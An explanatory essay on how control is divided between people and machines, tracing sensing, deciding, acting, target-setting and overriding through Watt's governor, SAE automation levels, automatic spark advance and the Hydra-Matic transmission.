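# Partial automation and the division of control between people and machines

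## What does it mean to divide control between a person and a machine?

In partial automation, a machine does some of the work of controlling a task and a person does the rest. A driver using cruise control still steers, and a pilot using autopilot still chooses the heading or altitude for it to hold. Engineers have divided control this way since at least the eighteenth century, first in mills and steam engines and later in ships, lifts, aircraft, trains and cars. They now do the same with AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of steps to complete a task someone has given them.

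SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, strongly discourages phrases like "the driver has control", because lawyers, engineers and ordinary speakers mean different things by "control". Saying that the driver "does not have control" can also wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority. It is safer to break control into smaller jobs and ask who does each one. These jobs are easy to see in an old car, because its driver did so many of them by hand.

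### A drive in about 1915

Ford advertised the Model T as simple, but its manual for owners without mechanical training contained answers to more than 140 questions (Ford, 1914).

Ford (1919) described two small levers under the Model T's steering wheel. The right lever was the throttle, which set how much of the mixture of petrol and air reached the engine. The left lever set when the spark lit that mixture. Before starting the engine, the driver pushed the spark lever up to delay the spark, then walked to the front of the car and turned the engine over with a crank. Ford told owners to swing the crank quickly upward and not, as a rule, to push it down, because an early explosion could throw the handle violently backward. Once the engine had started, the driver moved the spark lever down until the engine ran smoothly. *Controls of the Ford Model T*, a modern driving guide, adds that the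 car had no accelerator pedal, so the driver used the throttle lever instead.

According to Ford (1926), pressing the left pedal forward engaged low gear, holding it halfway gave neutral, and releasing it engaged high gear. The centre pedal engaged reverse, and the right pedal applied the brake.

The driver controlled the spark, the throttle and the gears. The driver also controlled the speed, but no lever set it directly. It depended on the throttle, the gear, the brake and the slope of the road, so on a hill the driver had to notice the car slowing and open the throttle. The driver steered, too, and chose which roads to take and which town to go to.

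Even this car was partly automatic. A camshaft opened and closed the engine's valves at the right moments without the driver's attention, and the ignition system fired each cylinder in turn once the driver had set the timing. Nobody in 1915 would have called this automation, but the comparison with later cars starts from a car that already performed some functions automatically.

### Five control functions

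Each item on the driver's list breaks down into some mixture of five jobs, the control functions:

- **Sensing:** finding out the present state of the thing under control, such as the car's speed.
- **Deciding:** working out what correction that state calls for.
- **Acting:** moving the lever, wheel or valve.
- **Setting the target:** choosing the state that the corrections are meant to reach.
- **Overriding:** cancelling or replacing a command that another controller has given.

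The driver of 1915 did the first four jobs for speed. The fifth, overriding, is a separate job only when there is a second controller to overrule, and nothing else in the car gave commands about speed.

Johannsen and Rouse, two engineers at the University of Illinois, arrived at a similar breakdown in the late 1970s. In *Prospects of a Mathematical Theory of Human Behavior in Complex Man-Machine Systems*, each wrote down everything he would do on an imaginary drive from Johannsen's driveway to Rouse's house, and they then merged the two accounts. The approach to a stop sign is written much like a computer program. The driver estimates the distance to the sign and checks whether it is time to slow down. If it is, the driver moves a foot from the accelerator to the brake; if not, the driver updates the estimate and keeps looking and steering. From the whole trip, they drew three activities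 to model: sensing and interpreting inputs, planning, and implementing plans.

The accounts are weak evidence of how people really drive, because the two subjects were also the experimenters and described a drive from their desks. They are still useful, because much of the conscious work they describe was making and monitoring plans, and the mathematical models of manual control that engineers had at the time captured only a small part of that work. Johannsen and Rouse also remarked that people usually accept the overall goal, such as landing an aircraft, as given and work out the subgoals themselves. Setting the goal therefore needs its own place on the list, because whoever works towards a goal may not have chosen it.

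### Feedback, the set point and Watt's governor

A machine can sense, decide and act without anything that resembles thought. The classic example is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted from windmills to steam engines in 1788. A steam engine in a mill speeds up when its load drops and slows when the load grows. Without a governor, an attendant had to watch for these changes and adjust the steam valve by hand. The governor took over both tasks.

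1. The engine turned a vertical spindle through a belt or gears, so the spindle's speed followed the engine's.
2. Two heavy balls hung from the spindle on hinged arms. When the spindle turned faster, the balls swung outward and rose.
3. The rising arms moved a collar on the spindle, and a lever connected the collar to a valve in the steam pipe.
4. The valve closed a little, less steam reached the engine, and the engine slowed.
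5. As it slowed, the balls sank and the valve opened again, until the supply of steam matched the load.

The physics is short. Suppose each arm hangs from a point on the spindle's axis, and ignore the weight of the collar. The pull of the arm has to do two things at once: hold up the ball's weight, *mg*, and draw the ball inward with a force *mω²r*, where *m* is the ball's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *ω* is the speed of rotation in radians per second and *r* is the ball's distance from the axis. If the ball hangs a vertical distance *h* below the hinge, the slope of the arm gives *r/h = ω²r/g*, and so

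*h = g/ω²*.

The mass of the balls and the length of the arms don't affect how far the balls hang below the hinge. At 60 turns a minute they hang about 25 cm below it, and at 66 turns a minute about 20.5 cm. A ten per cent increase in speed therefore raises the balls by more than four centimetres, which is plenty to work a valve.

This is feedback control, which means measuring a result, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference. Engineers call the target value the set point. In Watt's governor, the length of the linkage determined how far the valve opened at each height of the balls, so whoever adjusted the linkage chose the speed, though no dial showed it. The "comparison" and the "decision" were built into the geometry. The engine did not hold the chosen speed exactly. A heavier load needs more steam, and the valve opens wider only if the balls hang lower, so the engine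 settled at a slightly lower speed under a heavy load than under a light one.

The Model T's hand throttle stayed where the driver set it, so on a level road the car could run at a steady speed for some time. But the lever held only the throttle's position. Nothing measured the speed, so the car slowed on a hill until the driver intervened. A control that only holds its position leaves sensing and deciding to the person, even when it appears to regulate the result.

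Of the five functions, the governor took over sensing, deciding and acting. People still set the target, and an attendant could always override the governor by shutting off the steam. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets targets and watches while a machine does the continuous work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

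### Three levels of driving

The five functions describe how a controller keeps something near a target, but not how much depends on that target. Keeping a car in the middle of its lane and getting to Chicago by Friday are very different jobs, though both have a target.

John Michon, a Dutch psychologist, supplied the usual way of separating them in a 1985 paper on models of driver behaviour. Michon, in *Traffic and Safety*, an annotated list of his own writings, recalls that one of his questions was how to fit the various aspects of the driving task into one coherent model. His answer has three levels, which SAE International adopted along with examples:

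- **Strategic:** deciding whether, when and where to go, how to travel and which route to take. The driver of 1915 does this before touching the crank, and again at a fork in the road.
- **Tactical:** manoeuvring in traffic. The driver chooses a suitable speed, checks the mirrors and decides whether to overtake the cart ahead.
- **Operational:** the split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration that keep the car in its lane or away from a sudden obstacle.

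The scheme suits the tasks of making a journey better than the tasks of running a machine. The spark lever, for example, is hard to classify because adjusting the spark helps the engine run properly but has little to do with the car's path. The operational level is the closest fit.

The choice made at each of these levels limits the targets at the level below. The choice of town limits the choice of roads, the road and its traffic limit the choice of speed, and the chosen speed becomes the target for throttle control. Johannsen and Rouse drew the same structure as a block diagram, in which planning sets goals for the control activities below it, and those lower activities deal with much more frequent events. Picking a town and picking a speed of 60 miles an hour both set targets, but the first is a strategic choice and the second a tactical one. The claim that the person sets the goal can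 therefore be true at one level and false at another.

### Two scales of automation

Researchers have often wanted a single number for how automated a system is. The best-known early attempt comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report was written to describe how an operator and a computer might share the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, for jobs such as searching for and recovering objects.

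People now mostly meet the scale in the wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase:

1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
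6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The largest change comes at level 6, where the computer acts unless the person objects, instead of waiting for approval as it does at level 5. From level 7 upward, the computer always chooses the action, and the levels differ in what it tells the person about it.

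Parasuraman and colleagues asked which functions to automate and how far to automate each, rather than assigning one level of automation to a whole system. They divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer could then give the same system a high level of automation for gathering information and a low level for acting on it. They also warned that automation changes what people do and can make new demands on them, as well as replacing some of their work.

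The other scale, SAE International's J3016, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The current edition dates from April 2021. The scale is based on the "dynamic driving task", which covers all the real-time operational and tactical work of driving in traffic: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The definition excludes "strategic functions such as trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints", which belong to Michon's strategic level.

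| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
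| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

"Fallback" means responding when something fails, or when conditions go beyond what the system can handle, by taking over the driving or bringing the car to a safe stop. The operating domain is the set of roads, areas, weather and speeds in which the system is designed to work. What a level means in practice depends heavily on this domain. SAE International points out that Level 4 vehicles have run for decades as airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, while a Level 3 system that must handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

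The level depends on which feature is switched on, so one car can be at Level 0 on the way to the motorway and Level 2 once it is there. It also reflects what the manufacturer intends the person and the system to do, so the standard still treats someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car as the user who is ready to take over. Evidence about what people actually do has to come from elsewhere. The levels are not meant as a ranking or as an order in which systems must be introduced, though readers often miss this.

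### How one number hides the function that moved

Ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed without responding to the car in front, shows the difficulty. Like Watt's governor, it measures speed, compares it with the set point and adjusts the engine. The machine therefore does all the sensing, deciding and acting needed to hold a speed. The driver chooses the target speed, can override the system, and still does all the steering and watching of the road.

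SAE International puts this system at Level 0, "no driving automation", because under its definitions driving automation must respond to events outside the car, and ordinary cruise control does not. Adaptive cruise control, which also slows the car to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, is Level 1. But the two are easily confused. The Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars*, a plain-language guide to the same levels, gives "cruise control" as an example of Level 1. It also lists adaptive cruise control under Level 2 in its summary but under Level 1 in its examples further down.

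The ten-level scale also can't describe cruise control with a single level. Cruise control adjusts the throttle without asking permission or announcing each change, which would put that function around level 7 or 8. It gives no help in choosing the speed, so that function is at level 1. Averaging the two to a 4 would describe a computer that suggests a speed and waits, which cruise control doesn't do.

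Two systems can also have the same level number but do different things. Adaptive cruise control, which controls the car's speed, and lane centring, which does much of the steering to keep the car in the middle of its lane, are both Level 1. For any system, naming the function, the level of the driving task and who does it is more informative than giving a number, though it takes more words.

### Two claims to test

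People often draw two lessons from the history of these machines. The first is that control passes to machines gradually, meaning that machines take over individual functions in small steps, with lasting stages in which a person and a machine share the work. A function that moved all at once, a system that skipped the shared stage, or a function that went back to people would count against this claim. It also matters whether the change is supposed to be gradual within each machine or across all of them, because a new device can take over a job from the driver of one car overnight and still need thirty years to reach most cars on the road.

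The second claim is that people keep the choice of goals and destinations, whatever else they give up. A weak form of this is nearly always true, since somebody adjusted the linkage on the governor. The stronger form is that the person who uses the machine, or rides in it, keeps the strategic choices. The SAE levels cannot settle whether that is true. Even a Level 5 car leaves the destination to people, but only because the definition of the driving task excludes choosing one. SAE International itself allows for ride-hailing and delivery fleets in which timing, route planning "and even destination selection" may be automatic, following purposes that the fleet's dispatcher has defined.

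## How did the driver's spark lever disappear?

The driver of 1915 used the left-hand lever to choose how early each spark came. In each cylinder, the piston rises and compresses the mixture of petrol and air, the spark lights it, and the pressure of the burning gas drives the piston down. Because the mixture takes time to burn, the best moment for the spark is a little before the piston reaches the top of its stroke, called top dead centre. If the spark comes exactly at the top, the piston is well on its way down before the pressure has built up. If it comes much too early, the pressure pushes against a piston that is still rising. The spark advance is how far before top dead centre the spark comes, measured in degrees of crankshaft rotation.

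The lead has to grow with engine speed. A crankshaft turns through 360 degrees in each revolution, so at a given number of revolutions per minute (rpm) it turns through 6 × rpm degrees every second. While the mixture burns, it turns through

*degrees = 6 × rpm × burn time in seconds*.

If burning takes 2 milliseconds, that comes to 12 degrees at 1,000 rpm and 36 degrees at 3,000.

Real engines need less advance than this at high speed, mainly because the mixture burns faster. A fast engine draws its mixture in faster and churns it up more, and a flame crosses churning gas more quickly than still gas. Upton (1923), in *Spark-Advance in Internal-Combustion Engines*, credited this turbulence with allowing engines to run at very high speeds and still produce good power. He also showed that the burn need not finish by top dead centre. At the best setting, half of the pressure rise comes before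 that point, which is about three-quarters of the way through the burn. This reduces the calculated advance by a quarter at every speed, to 9 and 27 degrees in the example.

Besides speed, the driver had to consider how quickly the mixture would burn. Consoliver and Mitchell (1920) explained to students and repairmen in *Automotive Ignition Systems* that mixtures with too much or too little petrol burn more slowly. The mixture also burns more slowly when the throttle is partly closed. Upton traced this to exhaust gas left in the cylinder, and found that burn time grew roughly with the cube of the ratio between the whole charge and the fresh part of it. By that rule, a charge that is one-fifth exhaust gas takes about twice as long to burn as one with none. The ideal driver would therefore have advanced the spark when easing off on a level road and retarded it when opening the throttle for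 a hill.

### Setting the spark by ear

The Model T had no instrument that showed any of this. Ford Motor Company's *Ford Manual for Owners and Operators of Ford Cars and Trucks* (1919) taught owners to find the setting by trial. They were to start with the lever at about the third or fourth notch, then move it down notch by notch until the engine seemed to reach its highest speed. Beyond that point, the explosion came too early and they would hear a dull knock. According to Ford, good drivers kept the spark as far forward as they could without the knock, and moved it back only when the engine slowed on a heavy road or a steep hill. Moving it back too far lost power, overheated the engine and could warp, burn or crack the valves.

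The knock was hard to interpret. Ford Motor Company listed six causes and explained to owners how to tell most of them apart: an early spark gave a dull knock, carbon deposits a clear, hollow one, and a worn main bearing a dull thud on hills.

A mistake was more dangerous when the owner was cranking the engine, because an early spark could make the crank kick back and injure his or her arm. An electric starter removed that risk, but the same mistake could bend or break the starter's shaft.

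The lever was also less precise than it looked. Patterson and Coniff, in *The Model T Ford Ignition & its timing*, measured a system built mostly from original parts and found that each of the lever's 28 notches moved the timer by about 2.85 degrees. But the car normally took its ignition current from a magneto, a generator built into the flywheel, which supplied it in pulses 22.5 degrees apart, and the coil could fire only on a pulse. A driver could move the lever several notches without changing the spark's timing, then shift it by 22.5 degrees with the next notch. The full range gave only four timings, or perhaps five, so even a driver who set the lever perfectly could be about 11 degrees from the ideal.

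### Automatic advance is almost as old as the lever

Benz cars had a hand lever for ignition timing by 1893, according to Star Magazine's *Fire in the Hole*. In 1897 Alexander Winton, a carmaker in Cleveland, Ohio, applied for a patent on a device that adjusted the timing automatically. Winton wanted to control a car's speed by varying the engine's speed instead of using a large set of gears. He argued in *Explosive-engine* (1898) that this made automatic timing "in practice necessary".

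In his device, a turning cam lifted a rod and let it drop, which separated two electrical contacts and made the spark. The end of the cam was cut at a slant. At normal speed, a light spring had time to pull the rod across to the far tip of the slant before the rod fell. At high speed, the spring was too slow, so the rod fell off sooner and the spark came earlier.

James Packard, another Ohio carmaker, used a centrifugal governor. In *Sparking igniting device for hydrocarbon-engines* (1905), which improved on his 1901 patent, the governor slid a tapered cam along a spinning shaft as the engine sped up, so that the cam's slanted edge met the electrical contact earlier. Above a chosen speed, the cam slid clear of the contact and the engine got no spark until it slowed down, whatever the driver did with the throttle. According to a contributor to PackardInfo, an enthusiasts' site, at least one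 surviving car has the 1901 design.

Other inventors dealt with the kick-back. The governor in *Automatic ignition-regulator*, another early patent, reset the timing to retarded whenever the engine stopped, so a forgetful driver could not leave it advanced for the next start.

By 1920 several makes of car were sold with automatic spark advance. Consoliver and Mitchell described the Delco unit on the Hudson Super-Six, in which weights on a spinning ring spread outward against springs as the engine sped up. This turned the ignition cam forward relative to its shaft, so the contacts opened sooner. Atwater-Kent's K-2 unit, which also used governor weights, went into Hupmobile, Peerless, King, Franklin and Chalmers cars.

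These weights replaced the driver's judgement of how fast the engine was turning. They worked on the same principle as the balls of Watt's governor, but they only applied the spark advance a designer had chosen for each speed and did not correct the speed itself.

### The case for keeping a hand on it

The Hudson also had a spark lever. Consoliver and Mitchell wrote that the weights were meant to spare drivers the responsibility and uncertainty of setting the lever in normal driving, but they still saw uses for hand control. It helped with starting, different grades of petrol, changes in the weather, and very high speeds beyond the range of the weights.

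According to Upton, a timing error of 15 degrees either way reduced power and economy in most engines by a tenth from their best. He argued that hand or semi-automatic control could hardly average a smaller error, because speed and load change constantly on the road. He thought automatic controls could keep the right advance once the engine had warmed up, and left only two corrections to be made by hand, for a cold engine and for a dirty one.

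Ordinary drivers may have done worse. *Ignition Spark*, a November 1927 article in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, complained that many drivers left the lever fully advanced whatever the speed or slope, while others left it wherever it was when they took the wheel. A minority used it intelligently, and their engines ran better. The article gave no counts, and it compared this minority only with drivers who neglected the lever, not with a governor. The writer was not surprised that more and more carmakers were making the adjustment automatic.

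Some designs of the period kept only a minimal hand control. *Electrically-operated ignition control* proposed replacing the lever and its rods with a single button that retarded the spark by one fixed step. It presented this as enough because "all modern ignition devices" already had automatic advance within narrow limits.

### Ford's late change

Ford's Model A, sold from 1928 to 1931, still had a spark lever, with a range of 40 degrees. Ford Garage's *Nu-Rex Centrifugal Spark Advance Unit*, a technical page for owners of old Fords, attributes this range to the conditions of the time. Owners needed to be able to set the spark all the way back to top dead centre to start the engine by hand, in cold weather or on poor fuel. Once the engine was running, they had to move the lever forward again, and Ford Garage recommends moving it between a third and a half of its travel.

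Hand starting did not require a spark lever, though. Model A owners could buy an accessory, the Phillips Automatic Spark Control, that replaced a shaft in the distributor drive and made the lever unnecessary. Ford Garage's *Phillips Automatic Spark Control* (2005) describes an off-balance ring that tilted towards the horizontal as the shaft spun faster, and a spiral joint that converted the tilt into spark advance. At cranking speed the ring added no advance, so the spark returned to the timing needed for hand cranking.

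Jim Kellett ran a modern reproduction of the unit on a distributor test machine, and his readings can be set beside the simple sum:

| Engine speed (rpm) | Sum for a 2-millisecond burn (degrees) | Measured advance (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 600 | 7.2 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 24–25 |
| 2,000 | 24 | 29–30 |
| 3,000 | 36 | 29–30 |
| 4,000 | 48 | 29–30 |

The unit gives about twice the calculated advance at 1,000 rpm and well under two-thirds of it at 4,000. Its advance levels off because the spiral joint cannot turn any further, so the plateau is not a direct measurement of what the engine needed. The unit does show how far a practical device could depart from the calculated advance and still replace the lever.

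In 1932, more than thirty years after Winton patented his automatic device, Ford adopted automatic advance in the distributor of the four-cylinder Model B. The timing advanced from 19 degrees before top dead centre to about 32. This narrower range also protected the engine, which had higher compression than the Model A's, from a spark that came too late or too early.

### Load and knock

Weights respond only to speed, so they set the same spark timing for a car cruising on the level and one labouring uphill at the same engine speed. Vacuum advance also adjusted the timing for how hard the engine was working, which the driver had previously judged. A tube connects the engine's intake to a flexible diaphragm. When the throttle is partly closed, strong suction in the intake pulls the diaphragm, which turns the plate carrying the ignition contacts and makes the spark earlier. When the driver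 opens the throttle for a hill, the suction falls and a spring moves the plate back.

Upton had already shown in 1923 that such an arrangement could work. He found that the best advance was close enough to the sum of one amount that depended only on speed and another that depended only on load or intake suction. A distributor with both devices adds the two amounts mechanically, because the weights turn the cam and the diaphragm turns the plate around it.

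From the late 1970s, carmakers began to replace the weights and the diaphragm with a computer. Sensors measure the engine's speed and load, and the computer looks up the advance in a stored table, called a map. Engineers fill in the map by running the engine on a test bench at many combinations of speed and load. A map can hold almost any pattern of advance, whereas springs and weights allow only a few simple curves. A temperature sensor lets the computer correct for a cold engine, one of the two jobs that Upton had left to hand control.

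The weights, the diaphragm and the map all measure the engine's running conditions, but not whether the resulting spark was well timed. A Model T driver who heard a knock and eased the lever back was using feedback control, which the automatic devices that replaced the driver lacked.

The knock sensor restored the feedback. It is a kind of microphone bolted to the engine and tuned to the vibration of knocking. When it detects a knock, the computer retards the spark by a few degrees, then advances it in small steps until the knocking returns or the spark reaches the value in the map. The system could now make the corrections for poor petrol and a dirty engine that drivers had made by ear.

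### What the driver gave up

An owner who exchanged a 1931 Model A for a 1932 Model B gave up four control functions at once: listening to the engine, judging how far to move the lever, moving it, and overruling the result. Hudson had an intermediate stage in which the weights made routine adjustments and the driver used the lever for corrections, but later cars dropped the lever too. Mechanics kept some power to override the timing, since they could loosen the distributor and turn it to change the basic setting. The closest most drivers come to that today is choosing their petrol, since some engines with knock sensors can use more advance on higher-octane fuel.

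The choice of what to optimise also passed from drivers to designers. Drivers with a spark lever could feel the engine's power and count what they spent on petrol, and could favour one or the other, but they could not sense the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. Retarding the spark a little reduces these gases by lowering the peak temperature in the cylinder, but it usually also reduces power and increases fuel use. When governments began to limit exhaust emissions, designers had to balance power, fuel use and emissions, and they fixed that balance before the car was sold. Buyers could not change it or easily find out what it was, which Volkswagen later exploited with the emissions software in its diesel cars.

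## What did the automatic transmission take from the driver?

A driver in the 1920s listened to the engine both to set the spark and to change gear. A petrol engine needs gears because it pulls well only over a narrow range of speeds. It gives no pull when it is not turning, so it cannot move a car from rest on its own. Steam engines and electric motors can pull hard from a standstill. Makers of steam and electric cars advertised this around 1900, according to *Study and Test to Confirm Automobile Drivetrain Components to Improve Fuel Economy*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation (Hurter, Gott and Gottesman, 1979).

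A gear ratio is the number of turns the engine makes for each turn of the shaft that drives the axle. A high ratio, which drivers call a low gear, multiplies the engine's turning force but makes the engine spin fast even at low road speeds. *Hydra-Matic History*, on the car-history site Ate Up With Motor, explains why early cars needed more than one ratio. A gear low enough to get the car moving made the engine race above about 15 mph, and a gear suited to cruising at 40 mph could not pull the car up a steep hill.

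### Changing gear by ear

In the usual gearbox of the time, the driver slid toothed wheels along a shaft until the right pair meshed. If the teeth were moving at different speeds, they ground against each other. Changing up took timing and patience, and changing down took a technique called double-clutching:

1. Press the clutch pedal, which disconnects the engine from the gearbox, and move the lever to neutral.
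2. Release the clutch and press the accelerator until the engine reaches the speed that the lower gear will need.
3. Press the clutch again, move the lever into the lower gear and release the pedal.

The difficult part was judging the engine speed in the middle step. The 1930 Cadillac, for example, had a ratio of 1 in high gear and 1.79 in second. If the engine was turning at 1,500 rpm in high, the driver of an unassisted gearbox with those ratios had to bring it up to about 2,700 rpm before engaging second. Ordinary cars rarely had a gauge for engine speed, so the driver judged it by ear.

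Ate Up With Motor reports that few people mastered the technique, and that many drivers got into high gear as soon as they could and stayed there. Henry Ford disliked conventional gearboxes too, and allegedly did not learn to use one until his company was developing the Model A. The Model T's gears did not grind because they were always in mesh. The driver selected between them with pedals that tightened bands around drums.

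Inventors tried early on to automate the whole job. In 1904, the Sturtevant brothers of Boston built a transmission in which spinning weights engaged a low-gear clutch and then a high-gear clutch as the engine sped up. According to Hurter and colleagues, the change into high slowed the engine, and because the weights responded to engine speed, this tended to release the high-gear clutch again. The clutch could "hunt" in this way, slipping and overheating, unless the driver quickly moved out of that range of speeds.

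Preselector gearboxes left the decision with the driver but separated choosing a gear from engaging it. The driver moved a lever to the gear needed next, then pressed a pedal when it was time to engage it. This did not always save work. On the mechanical versions Hurter and colleagues describe, the pedal usually took more effort than an ordinary clutch, and the driver still had to time the change accurately.

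### Synchromesh

Earl Thompson, an engineer from Oregon, applied for a patent on a preselector in 1918. Cadillac, the luxury division of General Motors (GM), hired him as a consultant in 1924. Cadillac dropped the preselector but kept its device for matching the speeds of the gears before they engaged. After more than two dozen prototypes, Cadillac put this device into production in August 1928 as Synchro-Mesh.

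The gears for second and high no longer slid in and out of mesh. To select second, the driver moved a collar on the shaft towards a gear that was already turning. A cone on the collar pressed against a matching cone on the gear, and friction brought the two to the same speed before teeth on the collar locked the gear to the shaft.

Synchromesh took over the speed-matching that drivers had done by ear and with the accelerator. They still chose the gear, pressed the clutch and moved the lever. They also still needed some skill, because the lever had to move smoothly and deliberately for the cones to work, according to Hurter and colleagues. The early version did not cover first gear, which drivers could generally engage only when the car was standing still. Most passenger cars had something similar by the mid-1930s, but synchronised first gear did not become universal until about 1970.

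### The semi-automatic of 1937

Thompson's team at GM next automated the choice of gear. In June 1937 Oldsmobile, another GM division, introduced the Automatic Safety Transmission as an $80 option. The driver used the clutch pedal only for starting and stopping, according to *Hydra-Matic's Daddy* from Mac's Motor City Garage. Once the car was moving, the transmission shifted up and down by itself, and pressing the accelerator hard engaged a lower gear for overtaking. Green Car Reports says the name included "Safety" because drivers could keep both hands on the wheel.

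The driver still had a lever with a low and a high range. Accounts disagree about what the high range did. Curbside Classic lists it as third and fourth gears only, while Mac's Motor City Garage says the car started in first and skipped second in that range. Either way, a driver who wanted to use all four gears had to move the lever from low to high.

A spinning governor and the throttle position controlled the automatic gear changes through a complicated set of rods and levers. The governor measured engine speed, as the Sturtevant brothers' weights had. GM sold the transmission for just over two years, and by early 1939 Oldsmobile was road-testing its replacement in large numbers.

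### How the Hydra-Matic chose a gear

The Hydra-Matic went on sale in October 1939 as a $57 option on the 1940 Oldsmobile, according to *Inside the 1940 GM Hydra-Matic, The First Modern Automatic Transmission* (Mac's Motor City Garage). Cars fitted with it had no clutch pedal. A fluid coupling connected the engine to the car's wheels. It consisted of two bladed wheels facing each other in a casing full of oil. The engine turned one bladed wheel, which threw oil against the other and dragged it round. At idle the drag was weak enough for the brakes to hold the car still with a gear engaged.

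The transmission had four forward ratios: 3.66, 2.53, 1.44 and 1.00. The choice of gear made a large difference to engine speed. In a car with tyres 28 inches across and a 3.63 axle ratio, one of those Oldsmobile fitted, the engine would turn at about 3,200 rpm in first, 2,200 in second, 1,250 in third and 870 in fourth at 20 mph, ignoring slip in the coupling.

Oil pressure made the choice. Ate Up With Motor describes the parts:

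- **Governor pressure** rose with road speed. The shaft leading to the wheels turned a centrifugal governor like Watt's, whose weights opened valves that let through more oil pressure. The force on a spinning weight grows with the square of its speed, so Thompson used two weights of different sizes to make the combined pressure rise more evenly.
- **Throttle pressure** rose as the driver pressed the accelerator. It was zero with the pedal released.
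- **A spring** pushed each shift valve towards the lower gear.

There was one shift valve for each step up: first to second, second to third and third to fourth. Governor pressure pushed the valve one way, and the spring and throttle pressure together pushed it the other way. The valve moved to the higher gear when

*governor pressure > spring pressure + throttle pressure*.

These figures for the change from third to fourth are illustrative. Suppose governor pressure rises by 1 pound per square inch (psi) for every mile per hour, and the spring is equivalent to 18 psi. With the pedal lightly pressed, throttle pressure is 5 psi, so governor pressure has to overcome 23 psi to move the valve, and the car changes up at 23 mph. With the pedal on the floor, throttle pressure is 50 psi, the total is 68 psi, and the car stays in third until 68 mph.

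Oil pressure also helped to hold the valve in place after the change. When the higher gear engaged, some of the pressure that closed its clutch pushed on the valve too. GM's engineers called this a "snap-over action". If it adds 4 psi, the transmission doesn't change down again until the car is going 4 mph slower than when it changed up.

| Pedal | Throttle pressure (psi) | Changes up to fourth at | Changes back to third at |
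|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 | 23 mph | 19 mph |
| Half | 25 | 43 mph | 39 mph |
| Floor | 50 | 68 mph | 64 mph |

The gap between the last two columns stops the transmission from switching back and forth when the car's speed wavers around 23 mph. Moving the governor to the output shaft also reduced this switching. The governor then responded to road speed, which hardly changes during a gear change, so its pressure no longer fell each time the engine slowed.

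The accelerator therefore affected the gear as well as the engine's power. A driver cruising in fourth at 40 mph on light throttle could shift down to third by flooring the pedal, because 50 psi of throttle pressure and 18 psi from the spring easily exceeded the 44 psi opposing them. But the driver could not use the pedal to select a lower gear without also demanding more power.

Drivers sometimes wanted a lower gear than the automatic transmission selected. On a long descent, a low gear lets the engine hold the car back and spares the brakes. But when the driver's foot was off the accelerator, throttle pressure was zero, and the valves shifted to the highest gear the car's speed allowed. Nothing in the transmission measured the slope or the road ahead. Its springs and valves followed a schedule that engineers had fixed beforehand, as did the weights that advanced the spark in a distributor.

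### Gear choices that drivers kept or regained

The selector lever covered some of these cases. On the first Hydra-Matics it had four positions: neutral, high, low and reverse. High used all four gears. Low kept the car in first and second at speeds up to about 40 mph, for steep hills and unusual conditions. The driver still chose whether to go forwards or backwards. GM put reverse next to low so that drivers could rock a car out of mud or snow, but critics argued that people could select reverse by accident. GM changed to the now-standard order of park, reverse, neutral, drive and low in the mid-1960s.

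Low was too low for many hills, and in 1952 GM added a second driving range. Ate Up With Motor explains that in this range the Dual-Range Hydra-Matic applied full pressure against the valve for fourth gear, as if the accelerator were on the floor. So the car stayed in third until 65 to 72 mph, depending on its axle and tyres, however lightly the driver pressed the pedal. The other two valves worked normally. This gave drivers more control in hilly country and let them change down to overtake, though it made little difference to flat-out acceleration.

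Later cars let the driver choose every gear again. Porsche's Tiptronic, introduced around 1990, let the driver tap a lever to move up or down one gear at a time, and Ferrari put paddles behind the steering wheel of a road car in 1997. Many ordinary automatics now have a similar manual mode. Much as with the old preselector, the driver decides when to change, and the machine works the clutches and gears. Most such systems also block a change that would over-speed the engine.

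### How quickly people switched

Americans took to the Hydra-Matic quickly. Oldsmobile sold about 60,000 for 1940 and nearly twice as many for 1941, even though it raised the price to $100. About 30 per cent of Cadillac buyers paid $125 for it in 1941, and by 1942 around 45 per cent of new Oldsmobiles had it. GM had delivered almost 215,000 by the time the government stopped car production for the war.

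The transmission changed gear with a thump, and the chief engineer of Buick, another GM division, nicknamed it "Hydra-Jerk". It was slightly less efficient than a manual gearbox. Oldsmobile claimed that it cut fuel use by up to 20 per cent, but the saving came from the taller axle ratios fitted with it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) puts manuals at 34.6 per cent of new cars and light trucks in model year 1980, 9.7 per cent in 2000, 0.9 per cent in 2024 and a preliminary 0.6 per cent in 2025. The share may have risen before 1980, since the same table gives only 23 per cent for 1975, but the agency's transmission data for those earlier years are incomplete. Autoblog's *The Manual Transmission Take Rate for Models With an Available Stick Shift* reports a small revival, from 0.9 per cent in 2021 to 1.7 per cent in 2023. EPA's figures, which rest on data that carmakers submit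 for almost every vehicle, show a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 per cent over the same years.

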